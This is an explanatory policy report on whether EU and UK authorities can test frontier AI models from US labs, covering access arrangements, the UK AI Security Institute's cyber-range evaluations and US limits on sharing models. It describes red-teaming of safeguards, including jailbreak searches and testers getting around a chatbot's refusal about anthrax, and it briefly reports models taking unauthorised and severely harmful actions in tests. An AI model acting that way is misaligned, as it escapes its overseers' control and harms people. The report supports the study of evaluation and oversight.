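# Are the EU and other non-US governments prepared to assess frontier AI models from US labs?

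## What a government needs in order to judge a foreign company's model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or search a program for security flaws, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Governments want to know what such a model can do before criminals or hostile states find out by using it. The usual method is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer makes the model available.

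In 2026 the leading frontier models came from three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hardware and money explain much of this. Developers train the models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimates that the computing used in training has grown roughly fivefold a year. About 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity is in the US and about 5 per cent in Europe. EU start-ups attract 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI, energy costs more in Europe, and many of the continent's best researchers leave for richer American employers. CFG puts European models six to twelve months behind US and Chinese ones.

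That gap is too long for a European authority to learn much about the newest American model by studying a local one. OpenAI measured how often two of its models could turn software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 39 per cent for Sol's successor, released only ten weeks later.

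A government outside the US is still accountable for how these models affect its banks, hospitals and networks, because its banks and hospitals run much the same software as American ones. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. An attacker could exploit a flaw like that in a Portuguese hospital even if the model were not on sale in Portugal.

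The same skill also helps people find flaws in order to repair them, so governments also have an interest in getting the model to their own defenders. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that a financial crash AI helped to cause would cross borders. If Washington keeps models from foreign safety institutes, it argues, everyone, including the US, will have less evidence to work with when such a crash comes.

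### The public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and has more than 100 technical staff, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce.

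The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, does not enforce the act, and its interest in a model like Mythos is largely in cyber defence.

### The models of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations restricted access to Mythos models for cyber defence. Anthropic's eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials,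 while most European authorities heard far less. In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access and takes applications from security teams.

From June, Anthropic released each new model of this class in two forms. Fable 5 was the public form. When its classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to Glasswing partners.

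Launch dates matter here because several disputes depend on differences of a few days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to 9 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group on 26 June at the US government's request, though some accounts place the launch later in the year. The technology site tbreak (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and a notice from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, has the same date. Astra's launch date comes from an Axios news report, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

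| Model | Launch in 2026 | Who could use it at launch | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing's launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Anthropic's customers generally | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the US government | OpenAI |
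| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | A set of US organisations | tbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days | Axios |

Sol became generally available on 9 July, when OpenAI published *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, was open to all customers from the first day. Anthropic has since released another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs security teams and life scientists who want fewer restrictions to the company's verification programmes.

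### Three meanings of "access"

News reports in 2026 often said that a government had or lacked "access" to a model. They used the word for three arrangements that give a government quite different things.

One form of access is a briefing, in which company staff describe the model, perhaps with results from their own tests, and officials ask questions. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had this kind of access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico contacted, only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. According to The Decoder, the talks gave the agency insight into how Mythos works but no chance to test it. The BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, called it an urgent question whether tools this powerful would reach the open market, but Germany had no measurement of its own of how powerful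 Mythos was.

Defender access is permission to use a model to find and repair weaknesses in one's own systems. Glasswing provides this access, including to organisations well beyond the US. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reports that Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to begin with a group of testers and then widen defensive use through a programme named Daybreak Blue. A hospital network with defender access can find weaknesses in its own software, but it will not learn how much the model would help an amateur attacker or whether the public version's safeguards hold, because testing either requires deliberately trying to misuse the model.

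Evaluator access is permission to test a model in order to judge its risks. It can add to a company's own testing, as it did before the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic disclosed that AISI then made progress towards one in a brief testing window. AISI had also tested Mythos Preview in April and found a significant leap over earlier models. However, it could not say with certainty whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems, which matters a good deal to a bank supervisor.

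A government mostly can't measure a model's dangerous abilities by buying a subscription once the model goes on sale. Someone who puts hacking questions to Fable 5 gets answers from Opus 4.8, and so measures the safeguards and the older model. Even OpenAI, with all its staff and computing power, left Fable 5 out of a comparison with its own models on a genomics test because Fable 5 refused most of the questions. Expert testers found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run their own code in hardened browsers, but the version that OpenAI launched refuses to write such exploits. Evaluators can still learn something about safeguards from a public version, and safeguards are worth testing in their own right. How much more access evaluators need, possibly including access to the model's internal workings, is a technical question.

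### Four questions

How well a government outside the US can judge one of these models depends on whether its authority is told in time, can test the model, has the staff and equipment, and can compel the company or act on what it finds.

An assessment is "in time" if it comes early enough to change something, such as a release date or the order in which a bank patches its systems. The time available is short. OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the abilities of GPT-5.6 before the limited preview began, and general release came 13 days after the preview started. According to Chatham House, a US executive order of 2 June calls on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, cut from 90 days, reportedly after lobbying. The order does not give authorities in London, Brussels or Tokyo the same 30 days. An authority there that first hears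 of a model from the public announcement learns of it at the same time as attackers do.

Only evaluator access counts as being able to test a model. A good briefing or a place in Glasswing can do a lot for a country's security, but the government still has to rely mainly on the developer's word about the model's risks.

An authority with permission to test a model also needs the staff and computing power to do so. OpenAI used about 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in Nvidia A100 processors, on automated attempts to break the safeguards of GPT-5.6. A thousand such chips would have to run continuously for 29 days to match that. A public tester need not repeat the developer's whole programme, and AISI's result on Fable 5 suggests that a skilled team can find problems quickly. But it needs some computing power, either its own or lent by a developer. Anthropic has offered the US government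 both a "significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work with its evaluators, according to Anthropic's account of the June negotiations. Even without a test, a government needs technical staff to assess briefings, which consist largely of technical claims. CFG observes that European policymakers, with no leading developer at home, often depend on outside sources and have trouble assessing such claims.

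The last question involves two powers, testing a model and binding its developer by law, and a government may have one without the other. AISI tests by agreement, so a developer may decline. Yet Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute had already acted on the findings of its Mythos test. The EU had a binding law but no test, and it was unclear whether the law applied to Mythos. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. But The Decoder points out that, under EU guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

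The US government made the bluntest use of compulsion in these months when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it only days before, after weeks of negotiation.

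## Who was told about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published alongside the model. Before the launch, METR and Epoch AI, two research groups that measure what AI systems can do, also tested the model, and Anthropic gave it to unnamed "government organizations" and other outside groups to test for risks from hacking, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Many of the companies in Project Glasswing had been using it for several weeks by the time Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April.

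About two weeks before the launch, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model through a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic called the model a step change and warned of serious new cybersecurity risks. European officials who followed the technology press therefore had about two weeks' warning.

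### Washington and the banks

Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior US officials on what Mythos could do for attackers and for defenders. The officials included staff of CAISI and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks in the US. An unnamed company official gives the same account in Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and neither dates the briefings. The company also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but on launch day it was not clear to Platformer that the government was taking up the offer. Platformer's author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic.

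In its public announcement, Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions with US government officials" but named neither agency. It wrote that governments across the world had an essential role in securing software, and that protecting infrastructure was a priority for democratic countries. But it offered help to "local, state, and federal representatives", which seems to refer almost only to American officials. It named no foreign government, including Britain's, whose institute was about to publish a test of the model.

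The heads of the largest US banks received a warning on the day of the launch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called them to the Treasury's headquarters, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many were already in Washington for an industry group meeting. OODA Loop, a security news site, lists the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those who came. Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank, JPMorganChase, was the only one among Glasswing's launch partners.

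Accounts of the meeting's purpose differ slightly. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said Bessent had gone through the cyber risks to make sure the bankers knew about them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Miami Herald adds that Bessent and Powell urged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They had presumably heard about the model beforehand, since they acted on the day it was announced.

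Even in Washington, many officials who knew about the model did not have access to it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The Treasury was still asking for it on 17 April, ten days after the meeting with the banks. Other agencies had asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites sources who said agencies might get it in the coming weeks.

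A dispute with the Pentagon complicated these talks. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that would bar it from defence work, and Anthropic sued. A court blocked the designation in March, but the case continued. One administration official told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, and also accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials, and both sides called the meeting productive.

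### What European authorities had

The best evidence on Europe is Politico's survey of eight national agencies, carried out within about a week of the launch. Only Germany's BSI confirmed talks with Anthropic, and none of the agencies reported testing the model. A spokesman for the Dutch agency told Politico that the actual impact of the vulnerabilities was difficult to verify, Gizmodo reports.

That difficulty arose from how Anthropic published its findings. It gave technical details for only some of the flaws that software makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it released a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to check that it existed on the earlier date, but no one can work out the contents from the hash. An agency that suspected one of these flaws was in its country's hospitals could not use the hash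 to check, and had to wait for the details.

Outsiders could check the published cases. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a Mythos discovery. The Next Web took this as a sign that the launch was partly theatre. That is a fair point about this one flaw, but Anthropic claimed that Mythos had both found the flaw and built a working attack on it without human help, which is harder than detecting it.

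Politico's survey shows less than some later reports implied. It covered eight agencies, a minority of Europe's, and an agency that did not confirm talks may still have been holding them. Superintelligence Europe (2026), a daily newsletter, reported on 17 April that one of the EU's 27 member states was in dialogue with Anthropic. If that figure comes from the same survey, as seems likely, Politico had not asked most of the other governments.

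The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to tell Politico whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The EU's AI Office had a regular dialogue with the company under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. According to The Decoder, Politico got no answer when it asked whether that dialogue covered Mythos and whether the office had access to the model.

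On 17 April, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. According to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), he also said that the Code obliges a signatory to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* quotes him as saying, "We have received certain information". The Commission had therefore been briefed in some form by the second half of April, but Regnier did not claim that it had tried the model.

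Financial supervisors relied on banks for information. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was gathering information through its ordinary supervisory channels and had no special senior-level meeting planned, according to Superintelligence Europe. Banks without access to Mythos could describe their own defences, but they knew no more about the model than the ECB did. Later in the spring, the ECB did call euro-area banks together. The Next Web reports that the ECB had learned by then that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in financial software widely used across the eurozone.

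The Bank of England moved sooner. On 15 April its governor, Andrew Bailey, named Mythos in a speech at Columbia University and said cyber risk was the danger rising fastest on regulators' lists. Superintelligence Europe, the main source for this, also reported that a Bank of England group on operational resilience would brief large banks, insurers and exchanges within days. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said the company would release the model to UK financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

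The British authorities also had a government test to work from. AISI published its results on its public website on 13 April, so the ECB and every other supervisor in Europe had an independent measurement of Mythos too, though they could not ask AISI's testers to try something else.

### Was every foreign body left out?

Semafor reports that the model's first recipients were mainly US-based and included no EU-based bodies. The UK's AISI had the model, so accounts that say Anthropic kept it from everyone outside the US are wrong.

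The AI Security Institute (AISI) very probably had the model before the launch. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that AISI published comprehensive test results within six days of the announcement. Testing the model that quickly would be possible, so the publication date doesn't prove that AISI had earlier access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* doesn't give a starting date.

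Better evidence is in Anthropic's system card, published on launch day. It describes tests by an unnamed outside partner, which ran an early snapshot of the model on private "cyber ranges", simulated networks for an attacker to break into. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems. AISI reported the same two results a week later. Both texts also include the same caveats, that the ranges lacked active defenders and that the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The system card's passage uses the British spelling "defences", whereas Anthropic writes "defenses" a few pages earlier when describing its own safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the corporate attack would take an expert over 10 hours and AISI estimated 20, which is a looser match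 but not a contradiction.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood also writes that AISI had early access. AISI probably got it between 24 February, when Anthropic first let its own staff use the model widely, and 7 April, but nobody has published the exact date.

The claim of exclusion therefore holds for the EU's public bodies, none of which is known to have had the model in April. Glasswing's eleven named launch partners were also all American. The claim is less certain for the 40 or so other organisations, because Anthropic did not publish their names and Semafor's word "mainly" means a few could be from elsewhere. It is false for the UK, because the government had evaluator access before the launch and UK banks had a promise of defender access nine days after it. Germany and the Commission did not have access to the model but took part in some discussions about it.

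### The White House objects to a longer list

By late April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, in addition to the roughly 50 that already had it. The White House told Anthropic that it disagreed with the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, and an administration official confirmed it to Lowenkron and Anderson on the evening of 29 April (*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

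White House officials opposed expanding access to Mythos for two reasons. They feared misuse. In a recent case that Anthropic was still investigating, a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission on the day of the launch. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that officials also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use. At the same time, the White House was preparing an executive action to let more federal agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation.

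As reported, this was an objection, not an order, and it did not prevent the expansion for long. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, more than twice the number the company had proposed in April. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

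The argument about computing power is harder for other governments to answer. A foreign agency can address worries about misuse by showing that its buildings and staff are secure, but it can do very little about a shortage of chips at Anthropic. If the NSA and a European agency both want time on the same machines, the US government will obviously want the NSA to get it.

### Why the EU did not get the model

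Anthropic's stated criterion was that partners build or maintain important software. That explains much of the list, since the launch partners make operating systems, browsers, cloud services and chips that much of the world uses. It doesn't explain why European cyber agencies got at most a conversation. Anthropic gave no reason in its announcement, and the explanations in circulation all come from outside the company.

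Laura Caroli says the EU was sidelined because Mythos was not on the market there. That explains why Brussels could not easily demand the model. Farrell thinks the AI Act may also cover models that a developer is still training but plans to sell in the EU, though that is legally debatable. But Mythos was not on general sale in Britain either, and Britain had no AI law it could use to demand the model. AISI got the model because Anthropic agreed to share it, and Anthropic could have shared it with a European body in the same way.

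In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry, puts most of the blame on Europe. Ilves argues that the developer of a model with proven hacking abilities would face strict scrutiny as soon as the model reached the EU market. The developer would have to provide the AI Office with documentation, risk assessments and adversarial testing, and an infringement could cost €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic may have avoided these requirements by keeping Mythos in a closed preview, which on this view was a rational choice under Europe's own rules.

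The Decoder replies that Anthropic was hardly refusing to cooperate, since it had signed the Code of Practice, as had Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signature weakens Ilves's argument, especially if Regnier is right that the Code also covers risks from services not offered in Europe. But it does not refute the argument, because a company can be on good terms with a regulator and still prefer not to launch its riskiest product in that regulator's territory.

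A bigger problem for the argument from fines is that Anthropic also withheld Mythos from the general public in the US, where no such fines applied. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did so because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws, and that its own safety policy had not required the decision. Fear of fines might explain why no European company was among the named partners, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic would keep the model from a public agency that wanted to examine it. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) that by the end of May Anthropic was ready to let ENISA into Glasswing, although the EU still had the power to fine.

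Ilves also argues that the US government no longer fully trusts its European allies and now treats models like Mythos as strategic goods, like advanced chips. Companies can then cite EU regulation as a reason to restrict Europe's access, while the US government cites national security. Britain was better placed because it had signed an agreement with the US in 2024 to cooperate on testing advanced models.

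There is little evidence that the US government influenced who got the model in the first weeks of April. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court, and several federal agencies were still waiting for access. It objected three weeks after the launch, reportedly over misuse and computing power, not the companies' nationality. American distrust is more likely to have influenced the June list, which Anthropic drew up after weeks of work with the government.

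The remaining explanation is that Europe had no testing body that Anthropic knew and trusted. Ilves and The Decoder agree on this, though they disagree about regulation, and it fits the British case best. AISI had been measuring the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. Farrell describes how the UK government bypassed its own pay rules to offer technical experts double the usual civil-service salary. The institute could therefore give Anthropic something useful in return for access. Anthropic said it had used its outside testers' results in its own assessment of the model's risks. The AI Office had some specialists, but it was still having serious trouble hiring more the previous autumn.

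This is a better explanation of who got to test Mythos than of who got to use it. The British banks did not need a record of evaluating AI models to be promised access in April, and euro area banks could have used Mythos to search their own systems in the same way. They more likely lacked access because of some mixture of Anthropic's limited computing power, its caution about a product not yet on the EU market, and the order in which it chose to expand.

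## The UK's AI Security Institute: early tests, and a model it was not given

When the British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the best AI models struggled with hacking exercises for beginners. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that governments cannot write effective policy on AI until they understand the technology better. The institute's job was to keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. It would study models that developers publish and those they keep behind access controls, and its research would inform policy.

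In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". He wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). Cyber-attacks were therefore already among its main subjects when Mythos Preview arrived a year later.

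### Staff, money and agreements

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says its technical staff have worked in companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI and used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

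The ministry could hire such people partly because the government allows higher pay for technical experts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them at work in an Edwardian building off Parliament Square, trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had written themselves. Few governments have staff who can write such an algorithm, and few would let them use it to seek instructions for making anthrax.

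The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI in an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Its exact budget is less clear. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) announces another £500 million from the autumn Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million is for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no separate figure for AISI, so treating the whole sum as the institute's budget would overstate it, perhaps by a lot.

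AISI gets its models through voluntary arrangements with developers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information. The researchers also used early safeguards and classifier data while looking for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which it says it has recently expanded.

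CAISI is AISI's natural partner under the 2024 testing agreement between Britain and the US, although Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more capacity overall. None of these agreements requires a company to hand over its next model.

### The evaluation of Mythos Preview

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test. The simpler kind was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". AISI sorts these exercises by difficulty, from tasks for people with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise to tasks for experts. Before April 2025 no model had completed an expert-level task. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at that level, with an average of five attempts at each task.

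Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many, so AISI also built The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over completely. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network from the start. According to AISI, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

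With only ten attempts, three completions are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The averages are more informative because they also count the attempts that ended early, and they show a clear lead over Opus 4.6. The exact rate may not matter much to a security agency, because an attacker who can afford to run the model ten times needs only one success.

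The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, the industrial network, so its failure there is only weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

The lack of active defenders was a larger gap. The networks also lacked security tools that many companies install, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks where the attacker already has access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended targets. Its next step was to build networks with active monitoring and real-time response, partly because undefended networks would soon be so easy that tests on them would not distinguish the best models.

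The results were out of date within a month. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three completions of The Last Ones to six could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

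In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking abilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

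### What the government did with the results

AISI first used the findings to warn organisations, telling them to apply security updates promptly, control who can log in to what, configure systems securely and keep full logs. It referred them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber defence. The Decoder reports that AISI and the NCSC also published joint guidance on how defenders could prepare for frontier AI and use it themselves.

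Most of this basic advice would have been sound without Mythos, but it also follows from the result. The model had beaten a network with weak defences, so the organisations most clearly at risk were those that had neglected basic security, and they could follow the advice without access to the model.

It was harder to get everyone, including the government's own departments, to follow the advice. In late November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had helped, though the investigation was still going on. He ordered a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. More than seven months after AISI's results, the government had a good idea of what a frontier model could do to a weak network, but it still had to find out which of its own networks were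 vulnerable.

### Mythos 5.1

AISI kept its access through the early summer. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that AISI, the US government and other outside groups had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

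Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Within ten days the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to AISI before release, although comparable US organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The claim depends on the word "major", because AISI had seen only a few of the models it tested before their release. The change was that a company with a close working relationship with AISI had left it out.

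British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among US developers. The government was milder in public, where a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. The spokesperson added that no country could tackle these risks alone, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Astra test counts in the government's favour, since the model was OpenAI's most powerful and came out two days after Mythos 5.1.

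Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for comment and later declined to comment to Politico. It came closest to an explanation in its launch announcement, where it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". That explains the limit on customers but not AISI's exclusion, because Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations and AISI was still allowed to test it, as Ticong points out.

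AISI could buy Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, and try to break its safeguards. But it could not test the model without those safeguards, or check Anthropic's own figures before the launch. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in one simulation, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had good reason to want to run its own tests, because Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions when the institute tested it in July.

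The timing also put AISI at a disadvantage. It can still find faults in a model after launch, but a developer can fix faults found before launch without putting users at risk. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about half in the twelve weeks between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is only a rough guide to one pair of models, but it suggests how quickly results for the previous version become less useful.

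### The White House's request

On 24 September, Politico reported a likelier explanation, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. US officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also reports.

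A senior official told Politico that the models came from American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, and of Astra days before its launch in September. Perhaps the US had finished its own tests of those models in time for AISI to test them too, or perhaps the official was describing a new policy as an old one. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it isn't certain that it came before 1 September. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

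The request may also have come too late for three more models. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats them as the models the White House wanted to review first, which would make this the second time in a month that Anthropic had left AISI out. All three were on sale by the time Politico's report appeared.

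On this evidence, it would be unfair to attribute the decision to Anthropic alone. Most reports describe a request, which a company can refuse. But in June the US government had issued an order cutting off Anthropic's foreign users, so the company had reason to take a request seriously.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the policy and that US developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan for the reversal. Britain had also lobbied in June for an exemption from the US order, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic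 AI ban*.

A company that has permission to share a model may still not share it, and the launches since October are the best evidence of whether companies do. The newest models include Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November. It is not clear whether AISI tested either of them before release.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
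| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Very probably |
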